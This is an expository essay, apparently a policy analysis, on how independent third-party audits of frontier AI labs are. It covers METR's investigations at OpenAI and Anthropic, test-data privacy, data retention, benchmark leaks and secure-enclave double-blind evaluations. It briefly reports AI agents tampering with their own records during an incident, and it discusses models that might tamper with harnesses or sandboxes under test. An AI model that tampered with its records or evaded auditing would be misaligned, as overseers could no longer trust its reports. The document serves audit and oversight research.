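| Redaction | OpenAI could remove anything non-public except the general scope and terms | Anthropic could remove anything non-public, but METR could disclose that it had |

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions in advance. Six resembled questions that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the nature of the agents' test had contributed to their behaviour. The researchers were not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July, although by its own account related behaviour had begun in May and continued after 13 July.

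The auditors could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a second, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler and broader search. METR believes the additional data greatly strengthened the report. OpenAI did more than the original agreement required, but it could have stopped after the first two days.

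OpenAI even owned the tool the researchers used to read the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), far more than three people could read, so the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some copies of that model had taken part in the incident. OpenAI's filters blocked some of the work until the company turned them off. The company also raised the researchers' usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The researchers could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated.

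The AI agents doing the analysis missed some cases where the agents under investigation had tampered with their records. METR thinks they missed these mostly because the tampering was complicated, and does not suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol was protecting anyone. Still, a second analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check, and only OpenAI could have allowed it.

The investigators published 91 pages on the same day that OpenAI released its own 37-page account, according to Fortune (2026). They had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims, which a reader of both could easily miss. OpenAI limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report, and they paraphrased others. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

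The researchers acknowledge in a footnote to the report that they knew harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their claims and conclusions. Drawing on work by Meredith Whittaker, Adan and colleagues warn more generally that researchers who depend on a company's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access. A company can create this pressure without making any threat.

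### A verdict without most of its evidence

METR had more time at Anthropic and saw more. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

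That is a serious reason, and an auditor who insisted on publishing everything would probably not get access. But only Anthropic and METR can check whether that reason applies to the missing passages. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

Through this access, the public also learned things it could not have worked out alone. Anthropic's published risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration of its research at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which had read both versions, agreed in its *Review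 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had already disagreed publicly with Anthropic in May, when it found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion and criticised the report's use of a small staff survey (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR access again three months later. So an auditor that depends on a company for access can still criticise it publicly, although two reviews of one company are weak evidence of how other companies would react.

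How much an auditor gains from access to a model's internals also depends on the question the auditor is asking. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the networks' size, their access to a model's internals and the number of queries they could make.

- To measure whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than access did.
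- To detect a developer passing off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another, access was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, some access to the internals was crucial, but the benefit of more soon levelled off.

The first two experiments used small, purpose-built models, so their figures do not apply to a commercial chatbot, but the pattern is still plausible. An outsider with its own tools may do a good fairness audit through an API, but it is poorly placed to check whether the API's provider is being honest.

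### Terms that would limit the owner's power

Even if a company controls the data and machines its auditors must use, a contract can limit how it uses that control. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the agreement cover access rights, the handling of sensitive information, and the evaluator's independence and legal protection. Agreeing on access beforehand makes it harder for a company to deny it once the auditor finds something worrying. But it is difficult to foresee everything an auditor will need, as the second and third visits to OpenAI showed.

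Brundage and colleagues want standard terms across the industry, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose a waiting period for people who move between a lab and an auditing body, in either direction. Auditors would choose their own measures and could widen the scope as problems emerged. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A nonprofit would supervise the auditors using government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

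They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would tell readers how far to trust an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mostly about one system. Level 1 reflects the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all developers of frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

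The OpenAI investigation would probably rate no higher than level 1 on this scale, since OpenAI supplied the data and set the dates. METR's work at Anthropic had some features of level 2 but covered a single subject.

Miles Brundage's own institute, AVERI, shows why the proposed disclosure of financial ties would have to apply to everyone involved. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, according to The Decoder, and two of that company's staff helped write the proposals. Instead of each company paying its own auditor, the labs could finance a common fund, as a proposal published in Tech Policy Press suggests.

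The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, takes a looser view. It distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's work from assessments that test its claims by other methods. An auditor can reasonably borrow the developer's harness for the first kind, because the aim is to check whether the original test was done properly, and needs its own methods for the second. But the Forum lets developers decide when to bring in an assessor and how deeply to involve it, so a company could ask only for confirmation and never face a test it had not designed.

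Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune that nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts. European rules may limit that freedom. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts in June how independent outside evaluators should be and what qualifications they should have under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

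## Can the lab being tested see the auditor's data?

An auditor who tests a closed model through its API sends the company being audited every question in readable form. Running an open-source harness on the auditor's own laptop can keep the answer key private, but the company can still read the questions.

### What the lab can learn

Suppose an auditor sends a closed model 200 unpublished tasks to find out how much it could help someone attack a hospital's computer network. The developer can see the tasks and whose account sent them. From their content and wording, it can learn which dangers worry the auditor and what methods the auditor uses, such as posing as a hospital engineer or splitting an attack into harmless-looking pieces. If the auditor sends twenty variations on one task, the developer can guess that an early answer looked alarming. The developer also has the model's answers,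 so it could grade them and prepare a response before the auditor has finished writing up the results.

The lab's software may refuse or reroute an auditor's questions as they arrive. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the API refused flagged prompts, while Anthropic's own apps passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 retried the refused ones, and at 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Anthropic built the filters to stop misuse and applied them to both testers and customers, but a lab could use similar filters to treat prompts from an auditor's account differently.

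Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare this danger with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised official tests from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position, and ran the emission controls properly only during those tests. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when an outside test is taking place and controls the system throughout. It could serve a more cautious version to the auditor than to its customers. If it also knew that the auditor counts only the harmful requests that a filter catches, it could improve its score by making the filter block far more requests of every kind.

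### The mutual privacy problem

The lab also has secrets that an auditor may need. Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with sets. Call the model's owner M and the evaluator E. Iₘ is all the information the owner has, including the model itself and its training data, and Iₑ is the evaluator's information. Each side has a private set (Pₘ or Pₑ) that it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set: Rₑ is the part of Iₘ that the evaluator needs for the audit, and Rₘ is the part of Iₑ that the owner needs. There is a privacy problem if

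Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅

which means that the evaluator needs something the owner wants to keep private. (The paper's explanation of this formula swaps the two parties, but the formula is correct.) The problem is mutual if Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅ as well, so that each side needs something the other wants to hide.

In the hospital audit, the auditor needs a version of the model without safeguards, to test the limits of its abilities, and wants to know whether the training data contained similar tasks. The lab has reasons to guard both the model and the data. The auditor, in turn, wants to hide its 200 tasks. The lab's only reason to read them is to check that the person sending attack questions is keeping to the agreed limits, and reading the prompts is the easiest way to do that. That puts the tasks in Pₑ ∩ Rₘ. If the lab could get the same assurance without reading them, the conflict over the tasks would disappear,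 which is part of the appeal of secure enclaves (hardware-protected areas that hide code and data even from the computer's operator).

Labs have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report for the defence think tank RUSI, lists seven security risks, including model theft and tampering. Labs can also insist on protection much more easily than auditors can, since they can usually refuse an audit whose terms they dislike.

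A lab can explain how to get the best out of its model without seeing any of the test questions, so auditors don't seem to need to share them. Some would still say that auditors shouldn't keep any secrets from the lab. After METR, under an earlier name, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but they would rather see developers give auditors more access and information, which seems the better approach.

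### Who sees what under each arrangement

| Arrangement | What the lab can see | What others can see |
|---|---|---|
| Open harness on the auditor's machine, closed model reached by API | Prompts, answers, account and timing, plus the marking guide if the lab supplies the judge model | A cloud company that serves the model may see the prompts and answers |
| Hosted platform that stores prompts and logs, closed model reached by API | Prompts and answers, but perhaps not which customer of the platform sent them | The platform can see the prompts, answers, answer key and scores |
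| Government tester running the lab's model on the government's machines | Only what the tester reports, if the model's software sends nothing back | The government can see the test and holds a copy of the model |
| Open-weight model on the auditor's own machines | Nothing until the auditor publishes | Nobody |

A hosted platform adds a second company that can read the test. If the platform uses its own API key, it may hide the auditor's name from the lab, but it also collects many auditors' questions in one place, where a single breach could expose them all.

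A government tester with its own copy of the model can hide its prompts from the lab, but the lab then has to trust the government with the model's weights, its most valuable property. Open-weight models don't have this problem because the developer has already released the weights. An auditor without enough chips may still have to rent access from a hosting company, which will receive the prompts.

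### Zero data retention and its exceptions

An auditor who has to use an API can ask for zero data retention, a contractual promise not to store prompts or answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers that OpenAI will not keep this content after processing a request or let its staff review it. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review. OpenAI also promises not to train on business customers' data unless they opt in.

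Automated safety checks still run on every request. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed an extra system, Private Safety Processing, that looks for patterns across many requests. The customer either stores the content itself or lets OpenAI store it, encrypted with keys that OpenAI's staff don't have. When the system detects possible misuse, OpenAI learns the alert's category and severity but not the content. This is a small disclosure for a bank, but a run of cyberattack alerts on an account known to belong to the hospital auditor would reveal the subject of the audit.

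Anthropic keeps more data. Its *Covered Models* requires prompts and answers from Claude Fable and Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 to be stored for at least 30 days by default. The rule still applies when customers use these models through Amazon or Google, but the cloud company then keeps the stored data. Automated systems check the stored data. A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers can read flagged conversations, and a log that they cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic may keep flagged material for longer than 30 days. Its general storage rules have allowed it to keep prompts and answers that violate its usage policy for up to two years, and the related safety scores for up to seven.

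Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this by pointing out that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a prompt to get one past the safeguards. Auditors who test safeguards do the same, so Anthropic's systems are especially likely to flag their prompts and open them to human review. The rule makes sense as a defence against misuse, but safeguard tests are among the audits that most need privacy, and they get the least.

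Large customers objected too, and Anthropic worked with more than 100 of them on an alternative. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software still checks for misuse, but the alerts go to the customer and Anthropic's staff don't have to review anything. While it introduces this system, Anthropic is offering eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models for their "own internal business applications". Anthropic can withdraw the offer, and the offer's terms do not mention outside auditors.

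Even the strictest of these promises covers only what happens to a prompt after the model has answered it, and the lab's computers still have to read the prompt to produce that answer. Bucknall and colleagues also doubt that an outsider could verify that a lab was deleting the data, and they were unsure whether labs offered zero data retention to outside evaluators.

### Anonymous accounts, contracts and single-use tests

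An anonymous account hides the auditor's name, but the lab can still see the questions. Such an account is most useful for checking whether the lab gives the auditor special treatment. The auditor can send some tasks through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers with those the official account receives. This works only for models on general release, and it may break the lab's terms of use. An anonymous auditor also usually can't get zero data retention, because labs grant it to customers they have identified.

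A contract can forbid the lab from storing the questions, training on them or passing them to other teams. Such a contract works best when the auditor can find evidence of a breach, but copying text leaves little. Even a lab that complied with these terms could benefit, because an engineer who had read the hospital tasks could write similar ones without copying them.

Using each test set only once per lab requires less trust, because the auditor assumes that the lab will keep the questions. The auditor can still use the same set to compare different labs' current models fairly, since labs have little reason to share questions with each other. It is harder to compare a lab's new model with its old one, because the two are tested on different questions and part of any difference in their scores may be luck. New questions also cost money.

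### ARC Prize's semi-private tasks

ARC Prize combines several of these remedies. Its harness is open source, but ARC Prize has to send tasks to outside companies when it tests closed models, so it splits its hidden tasks into two sets. For the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 120 semi-private tasks, which have already been sent to commercial APIs, and 120 private tasks for the final scoring of its competition. The private tasks therefore cannot be used to test the leading closed models. Bucknall and colleagues give this as the reason OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the semi-private set.

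In its testing policy, ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every provider but accepts that some tasks may leak anyway. It plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year, before too many tasks have leaked. It also turns off web search during tests, because a model's search queries could expose the tasks online.

To detect leaks, ARC Prize compares scores on the public tasks with scores on the semi-private ones. Models can practise on the public tasks, so their scores there should be higher, and a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. For ARC-AGI-3, however, ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects semi-private scores to be higher, so a leak would widen the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless scored higher on the public games than on the official leaderboard. Since the public games are probably not easier, practice on them is a more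 likely explanation. Once models score close to 100% on both sets, the comparison can no longer detect a leak.

In June 2026, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because its hidden tasks would have been subject to Anthropic's 30-day rule. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it tested Opus 5 in July, but that model is not on Anthropic's list of covered models. ARC Prize now also lists scores for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, without giving the retention terms. If ARC Prize followed its own policy, Anthropic must have agreed to zero data retention. ARC Prize has some bargaining power because labs like to advertise their scores on its tests, but a small auditor with an unwelcome test has much less.

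### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

A lab can also see a test's data because it paid for the test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built with OpenAI's money. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch decided to hold back. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show these problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study questions that its rivals could not, and could refuse access to an outsider who wanted to check the test.

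Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. It announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, and named the company only around the time OpenAI announced o3. Even then it did not explain who owned the problems or who could read them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about OpenAI's role. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3.

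In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on the material. Nothing in Epoch's account suggests that OpenAI broke this agreement, but people who read o3's score when it came out didn't know they were relying on it.

The 50 held-back solutions give Epoch only a rough check. Besiroglu described these problems as unseen by OpenAI, but Epoch wrote in a fuller account that OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions. A lab with good mathematicians or a strong model could work out many of the answers. The set is also small. If a model solves about half the problems, the difference between its scores on these 50 and on the other 250 has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so an unfair advantage of 10 points could easily be mistaken for luck.

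Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers can allow for that access when they compare scores, but OpenAI still has it. In June 2026, Epoch released a major revision that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Some of those errors probably lasted longer than they would have in a public test, because so few people had been able to read the problems.

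## Can secure hardware hide the test from the lab and the model from the auditor?

A secure enclave could let an auditor test a closed model without showing the lab the test questions or taking a copy of the weights. The test and the model both run on a computer whose contents neither side can see. Google DeepMind and four partner organisations tried this in 2026 with a commercial model. The method worked, but the auditors still had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests.

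### How an enclave keeps secrets and proves what it runs

The operator of an ordinary cloud computer can, in principle, read everything in its memory. The operator can also run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) calls these the problems of privacy and veracity. An enclave deals with both using secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip.

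To protect privacy, the chip creates a new key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk. An operator who copies the memory or the disk therefore gets only scrambled data.

The chip proves what software it is running by signing a report, called an attestation, with a private key that it derives from its secret numbers. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, and the report lists these hashes.

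The hashes are of little use unless the auditor knows what software they stand for. Ideally, all the code is public and anyone who compiles it gets exactly the same file, so the auditor can work out the expected hashes and compare them with those in the report. The auditor also sends the enclave a random number, called a nonce, which has to appear in the signed report so that a dishonest operator can't reuse an old report. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just made, which the auditor uses to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave.

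AI models mostly run on graphics chips (GPUs), which need the same protection. In the system that *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, the GPU signs its own report, with its own nonce, alongside the main processor's. The connection between the two chips also has to be encrypted, which slows the model only slightly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

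### Hiding two parties' secrets from each other

An enclave protects a customer from the cloud operator. In a double-blind evaluation, the lab and the auditor are both customers, and each also needs protection from the other.

Trask and colleagues explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that takes two balances, outputs which is larger and then deletes everything. One of them starts the program in an enclave, both check the attestation, and each sends in their own balance.

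The millionaires can read the whole program, but a lab's code for running its model may reveal how the model is built, and an auditor's scoring code may reveal its methods. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide the sensitive parts of its code and show the other side the rest. The enclave then certifies that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions, such as ordinary arithmetic on tables of numbers, cannot send data anywhere.

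OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops PySyft, the open-source software that handles the exchange. A full evaluation has seven steps:

1. **Agreement.** The lab gathers its model's weights and the code that runs them. The auditor gathers its prompts and evaluation code.
2. **Launch.** One side starts the enclave and pays for it. The only extra power this gives is the ability to turn the enclave off.
3. **Attestation.** Each side asks the enclave for a signed report and compares it with the software it expects.
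4. **Rehearsal.** Either side can supply a fake model or fake test questions, so that the other can get its code working without seeing the real ones. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
5. **Upload.** Both send their code and private material to the enclave over encrypted connections.
6. **Approval.** Each side reads the other's code, apart from the blacked-out parts, and approves it. Nobody gets to read the other side's weights or prompts.
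7. **Running the test.** The enclave runs the approved code and sends the results to whichever side, or sides, they chose when they submitted it. It then shuts down.

In the paper's diagram, only overall scores leave the enclave, and they go to the auditor. In the AVERI trial, however, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers, so the full answers must have reached them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

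### The 2024 rehearsal and the 2026 trials

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, an open model standing in for Anthropic's own | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed Google model |
| Test | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset | For AVERI, unreleased MLCommons prompts; for Singapore's AI Safety Institute, its own prompts |
| Hardware | An Nvidia H100 GPU and an AMD processor, on Microsoft's cloud | An Nvidia H100 GPU and an Intel processor, on Google's cloud |
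| Time taken | 28 minutes 3 seconds | Not published |
| Running cost | Not published | Not published |
| Scores | Not published | Not published |
| Main stated limits | The model's design was visible to the researcher | Some of Google's code was closed to inspection, and Google's services verified the attestation |

OpenMined ran the 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Neither the model nor the questions were secret, so the trial tested only whether two organisations could agree on a computation and run it together. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that uploading the material, running the test and delivering the results took 1 minute 11 seconds. Writing and approving the code took the other 27 minutes or so, even with everyone on the same call. Participants also found that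 the process showed them too much technical detail, and they wanted something like the padlock a web browser displays for a secure connection.

The 2026 trials put real secrets at risk. MLCommons supplied prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of its safety benchmark, AILuminate. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute wrote its own prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context. Google supplied a commercial model whose weights it keeps private.

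Google announced the trials in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Neither the announcement nor the technical paper gives the number of prompts, the price or any scores. The paper says the enclave slows computation by less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from measurements during the trials. Outsiders therefore learned that the method can work and that a large company's lawyers and security staff would accept it, but nothing about how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is.

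Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and four are from AVERI, so the audited company helped write the account of its own audit. That would be a serious problem if the paper reported a safety score, but it matters less for a description of a method, particularly one that admits several weaknesses in Google's setup. AVERI also isn't trying to become a regular auditor. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes its pilot projects as attempts to get something working for the first time, and this project fits that description.

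### What AVERI still had to trust

The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud operator would need the chip manufacturer's help to spy on a customer, and the two have little reason to conspire. The argument is weaker when the cloud operator also owns the model, as when AVERI put the prompts it wanted to hide from Google on a computer in Google's cloud.

Trask and colleagues write that an operator who inspected an enclave's memory chips would find only encrypted data. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that enclaves are not built to withstand a physical attacker, so customers have to judge the building and its staff separately from the attestation. This was less of a concern in the 2024 trial because Microsoft, which ran the cloud, owned neither the model nor the test. Google could do the same by running Gemini in another company's data centre, but it would then have to trust a competitor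 to protect its weights.

AVERI also relied on Google to check the attestation, because Google's services signed and verified the report. In 2024, Microsoft and Nvidia provided this service. Anyone can run a verification service, so a public institute could run one without owning a data centre.

AVERI also couldn't rebuild the software, which would have let it check some of Google's work. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build also uses private signing keys, so nobody without those keys can produce an identical file. An auditor has to trust that the expected hashes Google publishes match the public code.

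Part of the code that ran Gemini was closed too. To avoid this, Google's engineers would have had to rewrite it using only functions from open-source libraries, which they judged too difficult for the project. The approved list therefore couldn't cover everything, and AVERI knowingly accepted the setup. Google's model software communicated with other programs through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. This gives some protection, provided the surrounding software blocks every other route out.

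Even if Google fixed all of this, the system would still depend on the chip manufacturers. Intel and AMD keep the lowest layers of their firmware closed, and a leak of a chip's secret keys would make its signatures worthless. Researchers have broken into earlier enclaves by methods such as causing hardware faults and measuring side effects of a computation, like its timing. Trask and colleagues point out that every customer gets the same firmware, which makes it hard to use against a single auditor, and that an auditor can refuse a chip with outdated firmware.

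The trials probably protected well against accidents, such as an engineer adding a log of test prompts to the next model's training data. Isaac and colleagues present such contamination as the main problem they want to solve. The protection was weaker against a company determined to read the prompts, although still much better than an ordinary API offers.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that would need less trust. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor of open design, which could monitor everything going in and out of the chip and sign claims about it. Trying to open the case would erase the device's secrets, including the signing key. The proposal is meant for rival governments as well as companies, so the case would have to resist a state's best engineers. Nobody has built a case that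 secure, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security.

Some alternatives don't depend on sealed hardware. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that also covered two of them, zero-knowledge proofs and recomputation. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove they did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. In recomputation, a checker repeats part of the work.

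### Is the tested model the one that customers use?

An attestation covers the software in the enclave, but the model's weights are data that the lab uploads. AVERI could not see them, and the published accounts describe no check that they were the weights Google uses to serve its customers. A dishonest lab could upload a more cautious version of the model. The enclave might make the substitution harder to catch, since the auditor has promised not to look at the weights.

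A hash of the weights could show customers that they are using the model that was tested. The enclave would compute the hash during the test and publish it with the score. The lab would then serve its customers from enclaves too, and a customer's software would check that the hash matched. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a version of this, with a working prototype on Amazon's cloud, in which enclaves publish signed test results to a public registry where users can look up the model they are using. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) suggests something similar for public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. An outside checker could confirm which model, marking guide and prompt template the agency had used, without the applicants learning how to exploit them.

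Such a scheme would be inconvenient for a lab that updates its models often. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, so after even a trivial update, the model's hash would no longer match the audited one. Someone would have to decide which updates need a new test. The hash also doesn't cover any filters the lab puts around the model, unless the lab submits those as well.

The auditor can also compare the enclave's answers with those from an ordinary customer account. This check is cruder, but it doesn't require the lab's help, only extra prompts that the auditor doesn't need to keep secret. If the model refused 90% of the harmful requests in the enclave but only 60% through the API, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation, because the lab's filters would normally make the API stricter.

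### What the results can give away

Even a perfect enclave has to release some output, and both sides can learn from it. If a test has 200 questions and the enclave releases only the number of correct answers, there are 201 possible results. A single run can therefore reveal less than 8 bits of information, about as much as one letter of text, so even malicious code could leak very little. But an auditor who sees only the total can't tell whether the model failed a question or the scoring program misread its answer.

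Releasing the full answers, as AVERI's trial did, solves this problem for the auditor. It does the lab little harm when the model is already on sale, because any customer can collect answers too. The auditor's test stays secret as long as the lab doesn't receive the answers, which often repeat or paraphrase the prompts. An auditor who wants to publish striking examples, or to help the lab fix a fault, has to reveal the prompts involved.

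Information can also leak without appearing in the results. An enclave that spreads a model over many chips has to pass data between them, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of these transfers could reveal something about the model. They list this as a problem for future research.

### White-box tests in the Pour Demain design

Seeing a model's internal workings can teach an auditor much more, but it can also teach a thief more. If a model has 80 layers and each produces 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, recording all of them would generate about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a 1,000-token exchange. No lab would let that much data leave an enclave without some control over it.

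Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an enclave for white-box tests and tried it with Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave hosting. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe the design on Tinfoil's website. The auditor could do four things:

- record the activity inside the network;
- alter that activity to see how the model's behaviour changes;
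- see which of the model's specialised parts handle each token;
- measure how sensitive an answer is to each part of the prompt.

The weights would stay inside, and controls at the exit would restrict and monitor what the auditor took away.

The trial used GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. Running a model this large on several protected chips is an advance. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that GPU enclaves could not yet handle work spread over more than one GPU. But GLM-5.1's weights are free to download, so, as in the GPT-2 trial, no lab had to decide whether to trust the arrangement with secret weights.

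To look inside the model, Pour Demain used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. Encryption slowed GLM-5.1 by 33.4% when the tool was in use, compared with 6.7% in normal operation, because the tool turns off a shortcut. A GPU needs hundreds of instructions from the main processor to produce one token. Normally the software records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction, but a replay would skip the tool's step of copying data out as each layer runs. With the shortcut off, every instruction crosses the encrypted connection between the chips separately.

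These percentages leave out a larger slowdown. In a more detailed set of timings, apparently for another model, a task took 0.445 seconds in normal operation without encryption, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and encryption. The complete setup therefore took almost five times as long as normal, and most of the delay came from losing the shortcut. An auditor renting GPUs by the hour would pay about five times as much for the same work. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better version of the tool could keep the shortcut for layers the auditor isn't studying.

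*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a similar design, with a standard interface that gives the auditor useful signals but not the weights. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production use, but the interface still has to be built and tested. Deciding what information may leave the enclave will probably be harder than building the interface. Controls strict enough to satisfy the lab may block the data an auditor needs to explain a worrying result.

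### Long agent tasks

Nobody has published a double-blind test of an agent, and the approval process fits agents badly. Both sides are supposed to read and approve code before it runs, but an agent writes new code throughout a task. They would instead have to put a sandbox inside the enclave and trust it to contain whatever the agent does. This could work for a self-contained programming task, but a task that requires web searches is much harder because the agent's queries leave the enclave and may reveal the test.

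Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make agent tests safer. They suggest that if a model tampered with its harness, weights or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop immediately. But the chip's report contains hashes made when the software loaded, so a later change in memory would not affect them unless another program kept checking. Trask and colleagues warn of the same problem with people, since an administrator who could log in might change the code after the enclave had signed its report.

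Long investigations also change direction. METR's staff asked OpenAI for more evidence after reading the first batch, and an auditor studying an agent would want to do the same. If each new version of the code took 27 minutes to approve, as in 2024, twenty versions would take about nine hours of meetings. The two sides could save time by approving a general program that accepts any prompts from the auditor, up to a fixed number, but then the lab wouldn't know what the auditor was asking its model to do.

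### Open code, a commercial cloud and a public institute

No single kind of owner could have run these trials alone. PySyft is open source, so the lab and the auditor can both inspect the software that handles their secrets. The protected GPUs belonged to commercial clouds, and few auditors could afford to buy and maintain their own. Singapore's public institute provided a test, and Britain's provided staff for the first trial and the tool for looking inside models. The open-source work also depends on outside money. OpenMined credits a multi-year funding commitment from Coefficient Giving, and its early backers included Google, Microsoft and Meta.

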